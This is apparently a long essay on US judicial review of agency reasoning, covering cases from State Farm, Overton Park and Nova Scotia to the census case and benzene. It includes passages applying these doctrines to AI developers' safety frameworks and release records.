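*State Farm* left it unclear whether an agency that changes a policy must do more than one that adopts a policy for the first time. The Court answered in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated isolated swear words on live television, but then decided to treat them as potentially indecent. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) recounts that Justice Scalia found no basis in the APA for reviewing changes more strictly. An agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give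 good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to prove that those reasons are better than the reasons for the old one.

Scalia wrote that an agency must explain a change in more detail when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. He also limited the evidence that *State Farm* requires. An agency may be at fault for ignoring data it could readily get, but a court cannot demand data that nobody can obtain. The FCC had no study measuring how a single swear word affects a child, and Scalia did not think anyone could run a proper one.

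Reliance helped decide *Regents*, the case about the programme that shielded people from deportation. Apart from the problem of Nielsen's late reasons, Chief Justice Roberts found two gaps in Duke's original decision. Duke had not considered how people relied on the programme, and she had not discussed ending its benefits, such as permission to work, while keeping the protection from deportation. The Attorney General's legal objection mainly concerned those benefits. Roberts compared this second gap to NHTSA's silence about airbags.

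Duke had also ignored what people had done because of the programme, such as enrolling in degree courses, starting businesses and buying homes. The government replied that the programme had given them no rights and had lasted only two years at a time. Roberts accepted that this might weaken their reliance, but said Duke had to weigh that reliance first. She could still have decided that other interests mattered more.

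Companies fared worse in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell them, and the FDA turned down more than a million applications. The makers argued that the FDA had judged them by standards that contradicted its earlier guidance. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit agreed, calling this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court reversed because, as the National Law Review explains, the guidance was too ambiguous and full of caveats to count as a definite position. The Court also held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion "is not a 'serious reliance interest'", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

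The FDA's one mistake was ignoring the marketing plans that applicants submitted. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the justices voted 9–0 to send the case back because the appeals court had used the wrong test for whether the mistake was harmless.

*Wages* gave the "change-in-position doctrine" its name. According to the opinion, as quoted in an article on the blog Notice & Comment, agencies may change their policies if they explain the change, show that they know they are making one, and consider serious reliance on the old policy. The people in *Regents* had a stronger reliance claim than the e-cigarette makers because the government had approved each of them individually under a published programme, while the makers had inferred a promise from hedged advice.

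### Should hard-look review survive?

Pierce, in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, wants the Supreme Court to keep the *State Farm* doctrine but warns that the Court could make a good case for overruling it. Most of the current justices say they follow the text of statutes closely, and the APA does not define "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 2008 Justice Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that the APA's text gave no basis for a related duty to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule. Pierce thinks the same reasoning would work against *State Farm*.

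Pierce would keep the doctrine for practical reasons. Congress rarely passes bipartisan laws any more, so each new president tries to reverse the last one's policies through agencies or by direct order. These reversals also show up in the government's legal arguments. It used to reverse its position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study found up to 20 reversals in three years. Pierce expects such reversals to badly hurt businesses and the public unless courts insist on reasons and evidence. He would extend the duty to the president, who is not an agency and so falls outside the APA.

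Claeys agrees with Pierce about the text but disagrees about the consequences. In The Regulatory Review's *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making*, he relies on *Pacific States Box & Basket v. White* (1935), in which the Court presumed that facts existed to support a rule unless the challenger showed otherwise. He argues that competent lawyers understood "arbitrary" this way in 1946, when Congress passed the APA. He also thinks voters should be able to change policy by changing presidents. In December 2025 a federal court set aside President Trump's halt to new wind-energy approvals because the departments' only justification was the president's directive. Claeys writes that under the older test, the order would have survived if anyone could imagine facts to support it.

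The historical argument is weaker than Claeys and Pierce suggest. *Pacific States* was a constitutional challenge to an Oregon rule about berry boxes. In *State Farm* the Department of Transportation asked for a similarly minimal constitutional test, and White refused, because an agency carrying out a statute does not deserve the same presumption as Congress. In 1943, three years before the APA, the Court in *Chenery* had also rejected reasons supplied by lawyers. But that case concerned an order, so there is some room to argue that courts in 1946 would have been more lenient about rules.

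Bolinder reads the early cases as applying deferential but still substantive review. In a 1936 case about telephone companies' accounts, Justice Cardozo asked whether the agency had acted on a "whim", but he also went through the company's objections one by one. Bolinder accepts the *State Farm* test and thinks the Court misapplied it to detachable belts, because NHTSA's reasons were weak but sufficient.

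Bolinder's main concern is when judges should apply the test after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That decision abolished *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If they find that the agency acted within its powers, they then ask whether its choice was reasonable and reasonably explained, and Bolinder wants them to be very deferential on this second question. He warns that if judges merge the two questions, they may defer to the agency about the extent of its own powers, which *Loper Bright* forbids.

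Other defenders think the doctrine is more secure than Pierce fears. Robert Glicksman, in The Regulatory Review's *Substance, Procedure, Reasoned Decision-Making, and the President* (2026), distinguishes rulemaking procedure from the requirement that a decision not be arbitrary. He argues that even if the Court cut back the procedure, agencies would still need a full explanation and record, because the Chenery rule stops them from adding reasons later. He concedes that they would have less incentive to provide these if the Court overruled *State Farm* itself. William Buzbee, in The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Rule of Law and Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), notes that recent majorities have kept applying the doctrine and that Justice Gorsuch in particular dislikes abrupt changes of policy. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, take a middle position.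 They acknowledge that the long explanations courts now encourage are in tension with the APA's "concise general statement", but think the two can be reconciled.

Still, Pierce has reason to worry. Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, finds that in APA cases the Court increasingly relies on the statute's text and on decisions from the 1940s and 1950s. Courts are also reviewing larger reversals than NHTSA's, including the 2026 repeal of the federal finding that greenhouse gases endanger health.

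Bolinder cites two studies of court rulings on agency decisions. Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule counted 64 Supreme Court rulings on arbitrariness between *State Farm* and 2016, and agencies lost about 13 per cent of them. Cass Sunstein and Thomas Miles found in 2007 that judges appointed by Democrats were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern. The second finding supports Claeys's worry about judges' politics, but a weaker test would not remove their political leanings. Neither study measures how many plans agencies improved or dropped because they expected a court to read their reasons.

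### Dropping a safeguard on an AI model

Suppose an AI developer has promised to release its strongest models only with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Tests show that users can get around the filter, and the developer proposes to drop it because it annoys customers and does little good. NHTSA made a similar argument about seat belts. Under *State Farm*, the developer would have to consider a better filter, along with any other safeguard already in its framework, such as limiting access to vetted users. It could not rely on its competitors' lack of a filter. If it said the filter's benefit was uncertain, it would have to set out the test results and explain why it was not running more tests before removing the filter.

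A looser risk threshold might need a fuller explanation under *Fox*. If the developer once found a level of capability dangerous and now finds it safe, it would have to explain what changed in the evidence. If it accepts the old findings but is willing to run more risk, it could say so and give its reasons. Customers who built products around the safeguard might have a reliance claim. Members of the public who had never heard of it would not, but their safety would still be an important aspect of the problem.

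A federal regulator that relaxed a threshold would face these questions in court, but a developer would not. SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish a justification, but it sets no standard for that justification. The developer can also publish it after the change, whereas NHTSA had to have its reasons ready when it acted.

A test that applies to changes in position also gives companies a motive to promise little. The FDA won in *Wages* partly because its guidance was too hedged to count as a position, and a developer with a vague framework could likewise deny that it had changed anything. The EU code of practice leaves less room for this because a company that signs it must justify the remaining risk for each model it releases, whatever it promised before.

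## Smoked fish, ozone and the census: the record, the objections and the real reasons

In *State Farm*, the justices were able to use NHTSA's own surveys against it because the surveys were in the administrative record. An agency normally assembles that record itself, so challengers need a way to find out what is missing from it.

### A road through a park

The modern rule comes from a dispute over Overton Park, 342 acres near the centre of Memphis, Tennessee. Officials planned to run a six-lane interstate highway through the park, destroying 26 acres and cutting the zoo off from the rest. Congress had barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding roads through public parks if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. If there was none, the project had to include all possible planning to limit the harm. The department announced its approval in April 1968 and again, for the final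 route and design, in November 1969, but never explained why no alternative would do. Local residents and conservation groups sued, arguing that the road could go around the park or through a tunnel under it.

The government's lawyers responded with affidavits, written for the lawsuit, saying that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that it was sound. Two lower courts relied on them. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) rejected them as "post hoc" rationalisations, citing *Chenery*, and because they were not the "whole record" that the APA requires courts to review. He sent the case back to the trial court to examine everything the Secretary had before him when he decided.

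Marshall said that judges should begin with a presumption of regularity, meaning that they assume officials have done their jobs properly until something suggests otherwise. But judges must still give the decision "a thorough, probing, in-depth review", asking whether the Secretary considered the relevant factors and whether he made a clear error of judgement.

Without a statement of reasons, even a full record might not reveal what the Secretary had considered, so Marshall allowed the trial court to make officials testify. Courts usually avoid questioning officials about their thinking. If the officials recorded findings when they decided, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning them. Officials who write down their reasons at the time therefore gain some protection from cross-examination. No statute required formal findings about Overton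 Park, but they would have given the department that protection.

Justice Black wanted to return the whole matter to the Secretary, because he found "not one word" in the record to suggest that the Secretary had tried to obey Congress. Justice Blackmun was more forgiving, since several officials had worked on the route for over a decade and much of that work came before the law protecting parks. The state never built the road through the park.

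### Smoked whitefish

Six years later, a federal appeals court in New York applied *Overton Park* to a food safety rule. Some fish carry the bacteria that cause botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning, and several people got it from freshwater fish in 1960 and 1963. In 1969 the FDA proposed that processors of hot-smoked fish brine every fish to a set level of salt, then heat it to at least 180°F (82°C) for 30 minutes. The final rule, in 1970, also allowed 150°F (66°C) with more salt.

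Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, told the FDA that the heat it required would completely destroy some kinds of fish. The federal Bureau of Commercial Fisheries also objected and asked for a separate standard for each species. It suggested that adding nitrite and salt would make lower temperatures safe, a method the FDA had already accepted for chub. The FDA conceded that nobody had worked out adequate times and temperatures for each species, but said that its standard was the safest known and that it should not delay. It did not respond to the suggestion about nitrite or say whether anyone could sell whitefish cooked this way.

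The government sued the company in 1976 for breaking the rule. Nova Scotia argued that the rule was invalid and did not claim to have complied with it. In *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp*, Judge Gurfein (1977) first had to establish what the record was, because the FDA had not kept one. The FDA had assembled one for the lawsuit from its files and the memories of people who had worked on the rule. It included scientific studies that the fish companies had not known the FDA was using.

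Nova Scotia tried to show that these studies were unrealistic. In some, researchers had injected ground fish with many millions of spores, far more than fish carry in nature. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, and Gurfein agreed, because a court must judge a rule on the agency's record. The company could not criticise the studies in 1970 because it did not know about them, and by 1976 it was too late.

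Gurfein therefore held that the FDA should have disclosed the data when it asked for comments. He wrote that withholding the data was "akin to rejecting comment altogether", because people often challenge a study's methods or the conclusions drawn from it. He made an exception for trade secrets and national security. He answered the worry that disclosure might lead to endless replies by saying that a single round of comments on the research would have been enough.

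The FDA also erred by saying nothing about whitefish. An agency need not discuss every point commenters raise, but Gurfein held that it cannot leave "vital questions" completely unanswered. Eight cases of botulism from hot-smoked whitefish were reported between 1899 and 1964, all in 1960 and 1963 and all from vacuum-packed fish. The industry then stopped vacuum packing, and from 1964 to 1970 it processed 17.25 million pounds of whitefish without a reported case.

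The FDA might have had a good answer, since botulism can kill and seven years without a case may not be long enough to rule out a rare danger. Gurfein accepted that public health could justify a rule that ended the whitefish trade, but the FDA had to say that it knew the rule would have this effect and thought it justified. "It is easy enough for an administrator to ban everything", he wrote. Because this was an enforcement case, the court could not return the rule to the FDA for more comments. It held the rule invalid for whitefish that was not vacuum-packed and ordered the trial court to dismiss the government's case.

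Pierce cites *Nova Scotia* as authority for the duty to answer well-supported criticism. The duty to disclose data is less secure. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *Vermont Yankee* that courts may not demand more procedure in rulemaking than the APA does. Kavanaugh relied on that ruling when he objected to the disclosure duty in 2008, although he allowed that disclosure may sometimes be good policy. The duty to answer objections has more support in the APA's text, because Gurfein derived it from the "concise general statement" that the Act requires. But it would be less useful without disclosure, since people can't raise detailed objections to studies they haven't seen.

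### Ozone from upwind states

The objections to the fish rule were blunt, but in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the justices disagreed about whether anyone had raised the crucial objection clearly enough.

The Clean Air Act requires each state to limit pollution that drifts into other states. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds a state's plan inadequate, it must impose a federal one. *Summer 2025 Update, Federal Administrative Law* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2025) describes how the EPA proposed to reject the plans of 23 states and, while still taking comments on those rejections, proposed a single federal plan for all 23. The EPA chose the controls that would reduce downwind ozone most cost-effectively, according to ELR's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), and assumed that every covered state would take part.

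Commenters warned that some states might end up outside the plan, in which case the EPA would need to redo its analysis and ask for comments again. The warning was at least partly right, because two appeals courts suspended some of the rejections. The EPA went ahead with the plan and added a severability provision, under which the plan would continue to apply to the remaining states if others dropped out.

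The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement against the states and industry groups that had asked for relief. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the severability provision showed that the EPA knew about the problem but was "not itself an explanation" of why the problem didn't matter. Perhaps the number of states didn't affect which controls were cost-effective, but if the EPA had an explanation, "it does not appear in the final rule", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA’s “Good Neighbor” Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024). The order applied only while the challenge continued, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The majority had decided only that the challengers were likely to win.

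Justice Barrett dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. The Clean Air Act lets a court hear only objections that someone raised with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period, and Barrett doubted that this one qualified. In her view, asking for new modelling if states left the plan did not amount to telling the EPA that its emissions limits depended on how many states took part. She also doubted that the limits did depend on this, because the EPA's documents suggested that it had set them using nationwide data about each industry, and the majority had no evidence that a different group of states would have led to different limits. The majority replied that the comments were specific enough and that the government had forfeited Barrett's other arguments by not making them.

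Barrett's rule would protect agencies from opponents who search thousands of pages of comments for an unanswered remark. But outsiders often can't be precise about a calculation that only the agency can run. A fair test might be whether a competent official reading the comment would have understood what was wrong. The EPA seems to have understood, since it wrote a provision for states dropping out. Barrett's doubt about whether the mistake mattered is harder to dismiss. If the limits really did come from nationwide data, a sentence saying so might have saved the plan, and people downwind lost its protection because the EPA left that sentence out.

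### The citizenship question

A court can check whether an agency considered the evidence and answered its critics without asking whether the agency believed its own reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a reason it did not believe.

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and civil rights groups sued. They feared that households with non-citizens would be less likely to respond, and that some areas would therefore lose federal money and seats in Congress.

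The government's initial record included the Justice Department's letter asking for the question. Shortly afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a memo saying that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and the trial court accepted this. The two sides then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The court also let the challengers gather evidence from outside the record, including testimony from officials, but the Supreme Court blocked them from questioning Ross.

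According to this evidence, Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get requests from the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff supplied much of the material for the Justice Department's letter. When the Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways to get the data, the Justice Department declined.

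Chief Justice Roberts was the only justice in the majority on both main issues. He and four conservative colleagues held that the evidence before Ross supported the decision and that Ross had explained it reasonably. But he joined the four liberals in holding that the explanation "seems to have been contrived". He wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", and this second majority sent the matter back to the department.

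Roberts kept the finding of pretext narrow. Officials may arrive with a policy already in mind, ask lawyers to find legal support for it, and have political motives that they don't mention. A court may not reject a stated reason just because there were also unstated ones. Ross lost because the only reason he gave did not explain what he had done. The Court did not say that a citizenship question was unlawful. But the census forms were due, and five days after the ruling the Justice Department announced that they would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

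Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He predicted "a Pandora's box of pretext-based challenges", as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*. He pointed out that the majority had found nothing improper in any single step. Justice Breyer thought the decision to ask about citizenship was unlawful even without the pretext, because the evidence indicated that doing so would produce less accurate citizenship data.

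Thomas is right that a determined opponent can allege pretext about almost anything, but the evidence against Ross was unusually direct because it showed a policy director still looking for a rationale. The case also partly answers the old worry that officials decide first and write their reasons later. Courts can catch this, but only if the internal papers come out, which happened here largely because the government corrected its own record. One court has since found pretext in the Pentagon's treatment of the AI developer Anthropic.

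### What agencies may leave out

Challengers seldom get 12,000 pages of internal papers. The presumption of regularity extends to the record, so a court normally accepts the agency's word that the record is complete. Officials don't have to testify because of the rule against probing their minds. The deliberative-process privilege lets agencies withhold advice and discussion that preceded a decision.

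The Supreme Court's *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021) set out the scope of the privilege. The EPA was writing a rule about structures that draw in water to cool industrial equipment and can trap and kill fish. By law it had to consult two wildlife agencies. In December 2013 their staff drafted opinions concluding that the proposal was likely to jeopardise protected species. The agencies' decision-makers neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA, and the discussions continued. The EPA changed its proposal substantially, and in 2014 the agencies issued a final opinion that the new version would not jeopardise any species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts under the Freedom of Information Act.

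Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices, held that the agencies could withhold the drafts. The privilege covers documents that staff wrote before the agency made a decision, to help it decide, but not the final decision or the reasons for it. A document is final if the agency treated it as its settled view, even if the agency labelled it a draft. A draft doesn't become final because nothing followed it, or because it prompted another agency to change course. An agency must also release any parts of a document that it can reasonably separate from the privileged ones.

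Justice Breyer, in dissent, distinguished these early drafts from the formal draft opinions that wildlife agencies send to the EPA. He thought the formal drafts should normally be public, because findings that a project would jeopardise a species appear there. Between 2008 and 2015 the Fish and Wildlife Service carried out 6,829 formal consultations, and only two ended in a final opinion with such a finding. By the time of the final opinion, the other agency has usually changed its plans. Breyer also doubted that disclosure would discourage frank advice, since staff already knew that formal drafts often became public.

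### Candour and concealment

The argument for the privilege is that officials will not speak frankly if their remarks may end up on the front page. SCOTUSblog's *Court Favors Deliberative Process Privilege Protections Over FOIA Transparency Goals* says the ruling let this interest in candour outweigh transparency. The argument is plausible, but the Court supported it with earlier cases and common sense rather than evidence of how officials behave. In the wildlife case, private criticism may well have worked as intended. Staff found a danger, the agencies kept talking, and the EPA changed the rule.

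But the same privacy can hide a false reason. The papers that exposed the census decision were internal discussions of the kind the privilege usually protects. Challengers can get papers outside the record if they show bad faith, but the best proof of bad faith is often in those papers. Separating facts from advice helps to some extent, because an agency can release its data while protecting what staff said about it. Critics can then test the decision even if they can't tell who argued against it.

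How much secrecy courts should tolerate also depends on how far they can trust the government's account. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents cases since January 2025 in which courts stopped applying the presumption to the government. The study, which the online journal Just Security published in October, groups the cases by the kind of conduct that led courts to stop trusting the government. The cases show that the presumption depends on how officials behave, though they can't by themselves show how often judges still apply it. In the census case, Thomas treated the presumption as something courts owe the executive branch. A government that loses it will probably have to disclose more of its internal papers to prove the same point.

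### What a developer's record would contain

If an AI developer had to use a comparable record to defend its reasons for releasing a model, it would need to collect the material as it went along and close the record on the day it decided. Otherwise it would be searching its files and its employees' memories years later, as the FDA did.

Test logs would belong in the record whether or not they supported the release. They should include abandoned runs and tests that staff repeated after a bad result, because a reader who sees only the last run can't tell how many attempts came before it. The logs would belong there even if nobody at the top read them. Courts generally treat material that an agency's staff relied on as having been before the agency, and an executive who decides from a two-page summary is relying on the tests behind it. Under *Nova Scotia*, outside critics would also need the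 data before the release, while their comments could still affect the decision. The developer would have to withhold some of it, such as genuine trade secrets and a model's detailed answers about making a weapon.

Drafts would mostly stay out of the record. An early version of a safety case is an attempt to work out what the company thinks, and staff should be free to get it wrong. But a finished assessment that the company had adopted as its view would be included, even if the company still called it a draft. This rule would leave a gap, because a report that managers never approved would stay private even if it led them to add a safeguard. A developer could fill the gap by saying in its final justification that an earlier version of the model had failed a test and describing what it changed as a result.

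Dissenting memos are the hardest documents to classify as privileged or part of the record. Suppose a safety researcher writes to the executives that a test for dangerous biological knowledge is broken and that the company should delay the release. The advice to delay would normally be privileged, but the fact that the test is broken would belong in the record with the other evidence about the test. The company should also have to answer the point, just as the FDA needed to answer the Bureau of Commercial Fisheries even though both were part of the same government. The justification could set out the objection and the company's answer without naming the researcher, which would protect candour better than publishing the memo.

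Messages between executives about why they wanted to release the model would stay out of the record unless something suggested the stated reasons were false. But a company has a weaker claim than a public official to the presumption of regularity. Courts extend the presumption partly out of respect for another branch of government, and a developer is a private business that earns money from the release. A reviewer bound to confidentiality, such as the EU's AI Office, could reasonably ask to see the dissenting memos and the executives' messages without first proving bad faith.

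## Leaded petrol, benzene and nuclear waste: risk findings under uncertainty

An agency can put every study it has into the record, answer every objection, and still not know whether a substance harms people. Between 1976 and 1983, American courts decided several cases in which the science could not settle the question. They upheld cuts in leaded petrol and an optimistic assumption about nuclear waste, but rejected a workplace limit on benzene and a ban on foam insulation.

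### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. It had found "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, particularly children.

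Refiners and manufacturers of lead additives sued, and a three-judge panel struck the rule down. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted facts showing that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount was itself a significant hazard to much of the population. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

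Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, or that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flaking paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference. The EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, about half the level at which doctors saw clear signs of poisoning. It used several kinds of evidence to show that lead in the air pushed people towards that level:

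- A calculation. Parts of some large cities had 5 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of air. A man who breathes 20 cubic metres a day and absorbs 30 per cent of the lead takes in 20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30 micrograms. With another 30 from food, he would reach the warning level within a year.
- A chamber experiment. Volunteer prisoners breathed air with 10.9 micrograms per cubic metre for 23 hours a day. In 18 weeks their average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms, while that of a control group hardly changed.
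- A tracer study. Researchers put labelled lead in one man's food for 160 days and worked out that 28 per cent of the lead in his blood came from the air.
- Population surveys. People in cities had more lead in their blood than people in nearby suburbs, but comparisons between different cities showed no consistent pattern. None of the surveys controlled for diet.

The EPA also suggested that small children swallowed lead that had settled in street dust. It called this a hypothesis.

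The industry found a weakness in each piece of evidence. The chamber air, for instance, contained twice as much lead as the air in the most polluted cities. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, agreed that no single study settled the matter but held that several inconclusive results that supported the same conclusion could together give the EPA a rational basis for regulating. He added that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate.

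Wright also rejected the panel's demand for proof that lead from exhaust was harmful on its own. He compared the demand to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen.

### Probability and severity

The Ethyl Corporation argued that the EPA could act only if harm was at least probable. Wright rejected a fixed cut-off for probability because danger also depends on severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify action just as a greater risk of a lesser harm can. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the harm. This means the agency may act when *p* × *S* reaches some minimum, where *p* is the probability of the harm and *S* is its severity. Wright never specified that minimum or calculated either quantity for lead.

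His main precedent was a 1975 case about a mining company that discharged asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water. The evidence that swallowing the fibres caused cancer was weak, but another appeals court let the government stop the discharge because cancer was such a serious harm. The court gave the company a reasonable time to comply.

Under Wright's approach, the EPA could rely on trends, preliminary data and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

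Judge Wilkey, in dissent, pointed out that every other government department that commented on the EPA's first two health reports had opposed its conclusions. The third report came out on the same day as the rule, so those departments never formally commented on it. Wright answered that the EPA had held three comment periods and circulated a draft. Wilkey's point about the departments is serious, but several of them had said there was no firm evidence of harm from petrol, and the statute did not require firm evidence, at least as Wright read it.

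### Bazelon and Leventhal

Two judges in the majority disagreed about how closely courts should examine the scientific evidence. Chief Judge Bazelon thought that review of such evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to insist on good procedures, so that scientists and the public could test an agency's reasoning. He also complained that the EPA's record was so badly organised that the court had to work out when each study had become available.

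Judge Leventhal replied that courts should show restraint but not abdicate review, because Congress gives agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts will check how they use them. He argued that judges already learn enough technology to decide patent cases and can learn enough toxicology to recognise an irrational decision.

Bazelon and Leventhal both thought the original panel had gone wrong by substituting its own scientific judgement for the EPA's. Bazelon took this as proof that judges should keep out of scientific questions. Leventhal thought the panel had understood the science well enough but had misunderstood how much certainty to expect. Their positions were closer in practice than they sounded, since Bazelon accepted that a court could still find a scientific decision irrational. But a judge who looks only at procedure can't tell a good answer to an objection from a bad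 one, so Leventhal's approach of examining the science is hard to avoid.

### Nuclear waste

Bazelon applied his view later in 1976, in a case about the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant. The Atomic Energy Commission had decided that the environmental effects of producing nuclear fuel and disposing of the waste were insignificant, so it saw no need to reconsider the plant's licence. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected. According to AASHTO, an association of state transport officials, the appeals court found that the agency had used every procedure the APA required. Bazelon's opinion nevertheless set aside the part of the agency's rule that dealt with waste, because the hearings had not tested the evidence thoroughly enough.

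The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in 1978, and Justice Rehnquist's opinion for the Court criticized "judicial intervention run riot", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978). Rehnquist explained that if judges could decide afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies could never know in advance what was enough, and would protect themselves by holding something like a trial for every rule. Congress and the agencies can still add procedures, but courts can't.

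The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the evidence supported the rule, and the question returned in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the rule. Its Table S-3 listed the environmental effects of the fuel cycle, and officials licensing a plant had to use the table without reopening it. The Court recounted that the original table had no figure for the long-term effects of storing the most dangerous waste, because the staff believed that someone would develop the technology to isolate it. Lawyers called this the "zero-release" assumption. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes one description of it as merely "a single figure in an entire Table" and another that says it meant "no impact at all on the human race" for at least 250,000 years.

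The NRC disclosed a good deal of the uncertainty when it explained the rule, though NRDC complained that the table hid it. The NRC said that water might enter a repository in a salt bed because of a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. It called the evidence that a suitable site existed favourable but tentative, and referred readers to staff studies. It said it thought leakage unlikely and was using the assumption only for licensing individual plants. It also deliberately overstated releases elsewhere in the table, which partly offset any optimism about storage.

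Justice O'Connor, writing for a unanimous Court, held that this was enough. The NRC was making predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, where a court should generally be "at its most deferential". Judges have no better way to make such predictions, and new evidence may not arrive for decades.

The NRC disclosed its doubts only in its explanation and the staff studies, while the table that officials used assumed no release. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its power plants. Deference, which in *Ethyl* had let an agency act against an unproven danger, here let the NRC omit from the table a danger it could not rule out.

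### Benzene at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits toxic substances in workplaces. High exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, but it had little evidence about the effects of exposure at or below 10. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected. All three had probably been exposed to other suspected carcinogens as well.

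OSHA relied mainly on its general policy for carcinogens. It assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. It estimated that companies would have to invest about $266 million in equipment and spend up to $205 million more in the first year. About 35,000 workers would have lower exposure, according to its figures.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's benzene limit by five votes to four, though no opinion had a majority. The statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air despite the risks. OSHA therefore had to show that exposure to 10 parts per million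 more likely than not posed a significant risk, but its policy had made industry prove that benzene was safe.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to OSHA to draw a line between them. OSHA did not have to calculate exact odds, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

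OSHA might have won with the industry's own figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low and said that the data didn't allow a reliable one. But over a 45-year working life, that rate would mean 15 deaths, or 1 worker in 2,000, which is close to the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might find significant.

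Justice Marshall, joined by three colleagues, accused the plurality of inventing a requirement that Congress had not written. He said the requirement put "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". Leukaemia can take more than 20 years to appear, and few employers had measured past exposure, so direct evidence about the effects of low exposure would not be available soon. He also argued that facts alone cannot determine how much risk is tolerable.

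Stevens's test proved less of an obstacle than Marshall feared, but it caused a long delay. The D.C. Circuit later called it undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks (*In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*), and in 1987 OSHA readopted the limit of 1 part per million, nine years after its first attempt.

### Foam insulation

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also lost in court, even though it had its own risk estimate and OSHA did not. In 1982, the CPSC banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools because the foam gives off formaldehyde gas. The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

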